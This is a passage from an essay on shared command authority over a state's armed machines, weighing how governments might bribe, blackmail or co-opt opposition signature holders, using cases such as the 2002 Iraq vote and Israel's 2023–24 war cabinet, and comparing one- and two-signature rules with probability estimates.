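Opposition leaders often support a use of force because they think it is right. If gunmen took over a power station, a holder who signed an order to retake it would be using their share of command authority properly, even if signing pleased the government. A rule that treated every consent as suspicious would push holders towards refusing.

The holder's motive also doesn't always match the order's effect. A holder who takes a bribe to sign a lawful rescue order has committed a crime but hasn't helped anyone seize power. If the government lies about a bomb to get the holder to sign an order to occupy parliament, the result may be a coup even though the holder took no bribe. Rules against bribery would not help in that case, because the holder lacked information.

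Bargaining isn't always a bad sign, either. A holder might agree to sign if the order excludes the university district and expires on Friday. Those concessions concern the operation, and anyone who reads the order later can see them. A promise to make the holder's deputy a minister has nothing to do with the operation and would not appear in the order. The law could let holders negotiate an order's terms but forbid either side to tie consent to anything else. This rule would be hard to enforce, since politicians seldom write such deals down, but everyone would know which deals were forbidden.

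### Bargains for office or policy

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2024), in *The Insiders' Game*, argues that American presidents who want to use force manage legislators, officials and generals by controlling who learns what and by offering benefits in return for support, such as a post or a concession on another policy. She argues that hawks can win doves' support with small concessions, even when the doves belong to the opposition party. Doves worry about looking weak on security, so backing a war may help their careers, and a concession on procedure may be enough.

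The 2002 vote on the Iraq war is a useful test. Dick Gephardt and Tom Daschle led the Democrats in the House and Senate under a Republican president, so they would have held the command shares if these had gone to the opposition's floor leaders. Saunders told the podcast Democracy Paradox (2024) that some Democrats were trying to negotiate a deal to constrain George W. Bush. Gephardt, who had opposed the 1991 Gulf War but wanted to run for president, made his own deal with Bush and then stood beside him in the Rose Garden without Daschle.

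Gephardt's signature would have been enough under a rule that required only one from the opposition. If the rule had also required Daschle's, Bush would have had to keep negotiating, though perhaps not for long, because Daschle voted for the war too.

Saunders also describes how the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg bargained to place John Foster Dulles in Harry Truman's State Department. Dulles had attacked Truman's foreign policy while running for the Senate, and his presence would give that policy legitimacy. In return, Dulles wanted an impressive title.

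Saunders regards such dealing as normal democratic politics, and these leaders may well have believed in what they supported. A bargain over a seizure of power would be harder to make. The president could offer the holder a ministry, but after seizing power he would no longer need the holder and could take the ministry back. The holder's party would also lose its chance of winning the next election. A shrewd holder would therefore want payment in advance, in a form the president could not recover, such as money held abroad.

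That should lead the opposition holder to demand much more than a legislator would for a war vote. But the president would have to buy off only one or two people instead of dozens of legislators, and he could divide the plan into orders that each looked minor.

### Blackmail and threats

A bribe can become a tool for blackmail. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under Peru's President Alberto Fujimori, secretly filmed himself paying politicians and other influential people. Each recording gave him leverage over the person he had paid, although releasing it would have exposed him as well. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast a recording in which he gave about $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman who had moved to the president's side. The broadcast helped bring down the government within about two months.

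A command-share holder who accepted one small favour could end up in the same position, and the government might never have to offer another. An intelligence service may also know about an affair, an illness or an unpaid tax bill before it approaches the holder. A threat against the holder's child would work even if the holder had done nothing wrong, and the resulting signature would look valid. Nobody can say how common this is, because successful blackmail usually stays secret.

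### A common interest against outsiders

Two rival parties may also agree because the same outsider threatens both. Katz and Mair (1995), in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, argue that established parties in Western democracies increasingly behave like a cartel. They still compete for votes, but they share public funding, access to broadcasting and state jobs. These arrangements make losing an election less of a threat to a party's survival and make it harder for new parties to break in. In Italy the main parties shared patronage, at times even with the Communists, who were formally in opposition. In many American states, legislators drew electoral districts that protected incumbents.

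If the thesis is right, a reserved share might protect the main opposition party without protecting opposition in general. Suppose a new movement holds mass street protests and looks likely to beat both large parties. The president and the main opposition leader could both sign an order to send machines against it, and that order would pass the signature check.

Herbert Kitschelt argued in 2000 that party cartels tend to break down because each party can gain by breaking ranks and courting voters whom the others neglect. Katz and Mair had themselves expected cartels to develop unevenly, going furthest in countries with generous state funding and a habit of cooperation, such as Austria and Sweden, and least far in Britain. They defended and clarified their use of the word "collusion" in their 2009 restatement, *The Cartel Party Thesis*, but researchers still lack good evidence of the mechanism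 that would connect the thesis's proposed causes to their effects.

Sharing subsidies is also much less serious than approving violence, and the countries where Katz and Mair expected most collusion are stable democracies. Their thesis is a reason not to give every reserved share to the largest opposition party, but it does not show that such a party would help the government crush a third party.

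### Israel's war cabinet and gradual co-optation

An opposition holder can be co-opted without any corrupt offer. The holder learns secrets that they cannot share with colleagues, as members of the Gang of Eight do, and relies more and more on the officials who can discuss them. After signing ten orders, the holder can hardly condemn the operation without condemning their own judgement. Saunders argues that politicians who have put their names to a war want it to go well and so pay attention to it, which is a reason for some optimism. Some politicians who supported the Iraq war quickly abandoned it when it went badly.

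Israel's war cabinet of 2023 and 2024 is the best recent example of an opposition leader helping direct a war. Benny Gantz, a former military chief who led the opposition party National Unity, joined Benjamin Netanyahu's government on October 11, 2023, four days after Hamas attacked Israel. The official opposition leader, Yair Lapid, stayed out because Netanyahu would not remove two far-right ministers from the security cabinet, according to Brookings' *What Benny Gantz’s resignation means for Israeli policy and politics*.

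Gantz's main demand was a small war cabinet. The army answers to the Israeli cabinet as a whole, which leaves most decisions to a security cabinet that then had ten members. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Case for a Lean, Unified Wartime Cabinet* explains that with two or three votes there, National Unity would have had no effect on the war. The war cabinet had three full members: Netanyahu, his defence minister Yoav Gallant, and Gantz. The far-right ministers had no seat. Netanyahu also agreed to freeze his plan to overhaul the courts, according to the Manila Bulletin (2023).

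None of this gave Gantz a veto. The larger security cabinet kept the power to set strategy, and Netanyahu had wanted to keep final decisions for himself, as Globes' *Netanyahu and Gantz form national emergency gov't* (2023) reported.

Gantz's party may have stopped a second war on the day it joined. Gallant and most of the high command wanted to strike Hezbollah in Lebanon, but Netanyahu decided against it, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gadi Eisenkot, Gantz's colleague and an observer in the war cabinet, said that their presence had "unequivocally" prevented a bad decision. But Arab News' *An Israeli preemptive strike against Hezbollah was averted* also cites a newspaper report that a call from President Joe Biden was key.

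The Jewish Press (2023) reports one journalist's claim that Netanyahu sent an ally to hurry Gantz and Eisenkot into the government that day because of the proposed strike. If that is true, Netanyahu may have been using the opposition to outweigh his own defence minister. The decision to stop the strike is also disputed. According to L'Orient Today, Gallant later called it the greatest missed security opportunity in Israel's history.

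Gantz had less success when he disagreed with Netanyahu himself. In May 2024 he threatened to leave unless the government adopted a plan that included returning the hostages and arranging a civilian administration for Gaza. Netanyahu rejected the demand at once. His original coalition had 64 of the 120 seats in parliament, so Gantz's departure could not bring it down, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Gantz resigned on June 9, and Netanyahu dissolved the war cabinet soon after, according to ABC News' *Netanyahu dissolves influential war Cabinet after key partner bolted from government*.

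Meanwhile, the government had benefited from Gantz's presence. He had good relations with American officials, and his membership made Israel more credible to its partners, according to CBS News' *Benny Gantz, an Israeli War Cabinet member, resigns from government* (2024). Brookings adds that having him in government made large protests against Netanyahu less likely.

Gantz's party became the most popular in the country for a time but then fell apart. He withdrew eight days before the election of October 27, 2026, with his party below 1 percent in the polls, according to i24NEWS's *Gantz says he will not run in upcoming elections* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Blue and White’s Benny Gantz pulls out of race* blames the decline partly on his decisions to join Netanyahu in 2020 and 2023. But serving in the war cabinet did not ruin everyone who joined it, since Eisenkot, who joined and left with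 Gantz, led the main opposition bloc into the same election.

Gantz openly supported a war that he thought necessary and left when he lost the argument about its aims, so this was not collusion. His experience shows how little an opposition leader can do when the government needs their reputation but not their consent. A leader whose share of command was indispensable could stop the next order by withdrawing. That would be a much stronger position, and it would give the government more reason to win that person over by other means.

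### One signature or two

Suppose there are two opposition holders. The government can corrupt each with probability 0.1, and each is unavailable to sign a lawful order with probability 0.1, independently of the other. If either signature is enough, the government can get an abusive order signed with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. A lawful order fails only if both holders are unavailable, which has probability 0.1², or 0.01. If the rule requires both signatures, the government can get an abusive order signed with probability 0.01, and a lawful order fails with probability 0.19.

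Which rule is better depends on the kind of order. Suppose one order in a thousand is an abuse. Requiring both signatures then does less expected harm only if a successful abuse is more than 999 times as bad as a blocked lawful order. A ratio that high seems plausible for sending ground robots into the capital, but not for sending them after smugglers on a remote border.

The independence assumption makes both designs look better than they are, because their appeal rests mainly on the 0.01 figure, which holds only if the two holders fail independently. Leaders of the same party are likely to decide alike, as in the six-holder example, and one attack on the capital could put both out of reach. The table shows what happens as the two holders' behaviour becomes more alike.

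| Relation between the two holders | Abuse gets through if one signature is enough | Lawful order fails if one is enough | Abuse gets through if both are needed | Lawful order fails if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| Always the same | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the second holder adds nothing. The 0.19 improves, but a state requires both signatures in order to get the 0.01.

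A government also plans its approach rather than acting at random. If it needs one signature, it can start with the weaker holder and try the other if that fails. If it needs two, it can tell the second holder that the first has already agreed. The chance of corrupting someone may therefore be well above 0.1 for a government that badly wants the signature.

A third holder would help if the three were fairly independent. If an order needed signatures from any two of them, an abusive order would go through with probability 0.028, and a lawful order would fail with the same probability.

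### Making collusion harder

Choosing holders from rival parties directly targets the correlation and is probably the most useful remedy. A party outside the main bargain has the least reason to join it. Gantz campaigned in 2026 for a broad government that would leave out the Arab parties, which won 19 seats in an early count reported by The Times of Israel's *‘We fought a machine’*. If only Israel's two main blocs had held shares, those parties would have had no say over an order aimed at their voters. But rivals share secrets less willingly and may take longer to agree, and a small party may go along in exchange for less. Where only one opposition party exists, holders from competing factions would be a weaker substitute.

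Signed records would deter holders who care about their reputations. After a fixed period, the state could publish consents as well as refusals, together with any job, contract or payment that the holder or their relatives received in the meantime. This would not delay the order, but it would eventually reveal operations that the armed forces might prefer to keep secret. A government that had seized power would not publish the records, but copies held by a court and by each party would make them harder to destroy.

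The lawyer on each holder's staff should answer to the holder's party, not to the government. This lawyer could spot a deceptive order and make it harder for the holder to claim ignorance later, though the legal review might add an hour to each order. It would do little to prevent bribery, since a corrupt holder can ignore the lawyer's advice.

Rotation gives officials less time to win over each holder, but it brings in less experienced people and increases the number who know secrets. It also gives the government more people to try to corrupt. If the government tried to corrupt five successive pairs of holders, and each holder independently had a 10% chance of going along, it would find at least one signer with probability 0.65, which is enough under the one-signature rule. It would corrupt both members of some pair, as the two-signature rule requires, with probability 0.05. Rotation is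 therefore much safer when the rule requires both signatures.

Holders and their families would need guards whom the government cannot appoint or withdraw. Holders' movements would be less secret because the guards would know them. The signing device could also accept a duress code that makes it appear to malfunction while alerting the other holders. Using the code would stop the order until someone found out what had happened, so a false alarm could delay a genuine rescue.

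Finally, every opposition holder should receive every order, even when one signature is enough, and any of them should have the legal right to alert the full legislature. If the president had persuaded Gephardt to sign, Daschle could have warned the Senate. An alert would probably end the operation's secrecy, so the law might limit the right to orders for forces at home and have the legislature meet first in closed session. An alert need not delay the operation, but in the capital a warning that arrives after the machines have moved may be too late. For orders to act in the capital, the law could suspend the operation for an hour after an alert, but a single holder could then also delay a lawful rescue by an hour.
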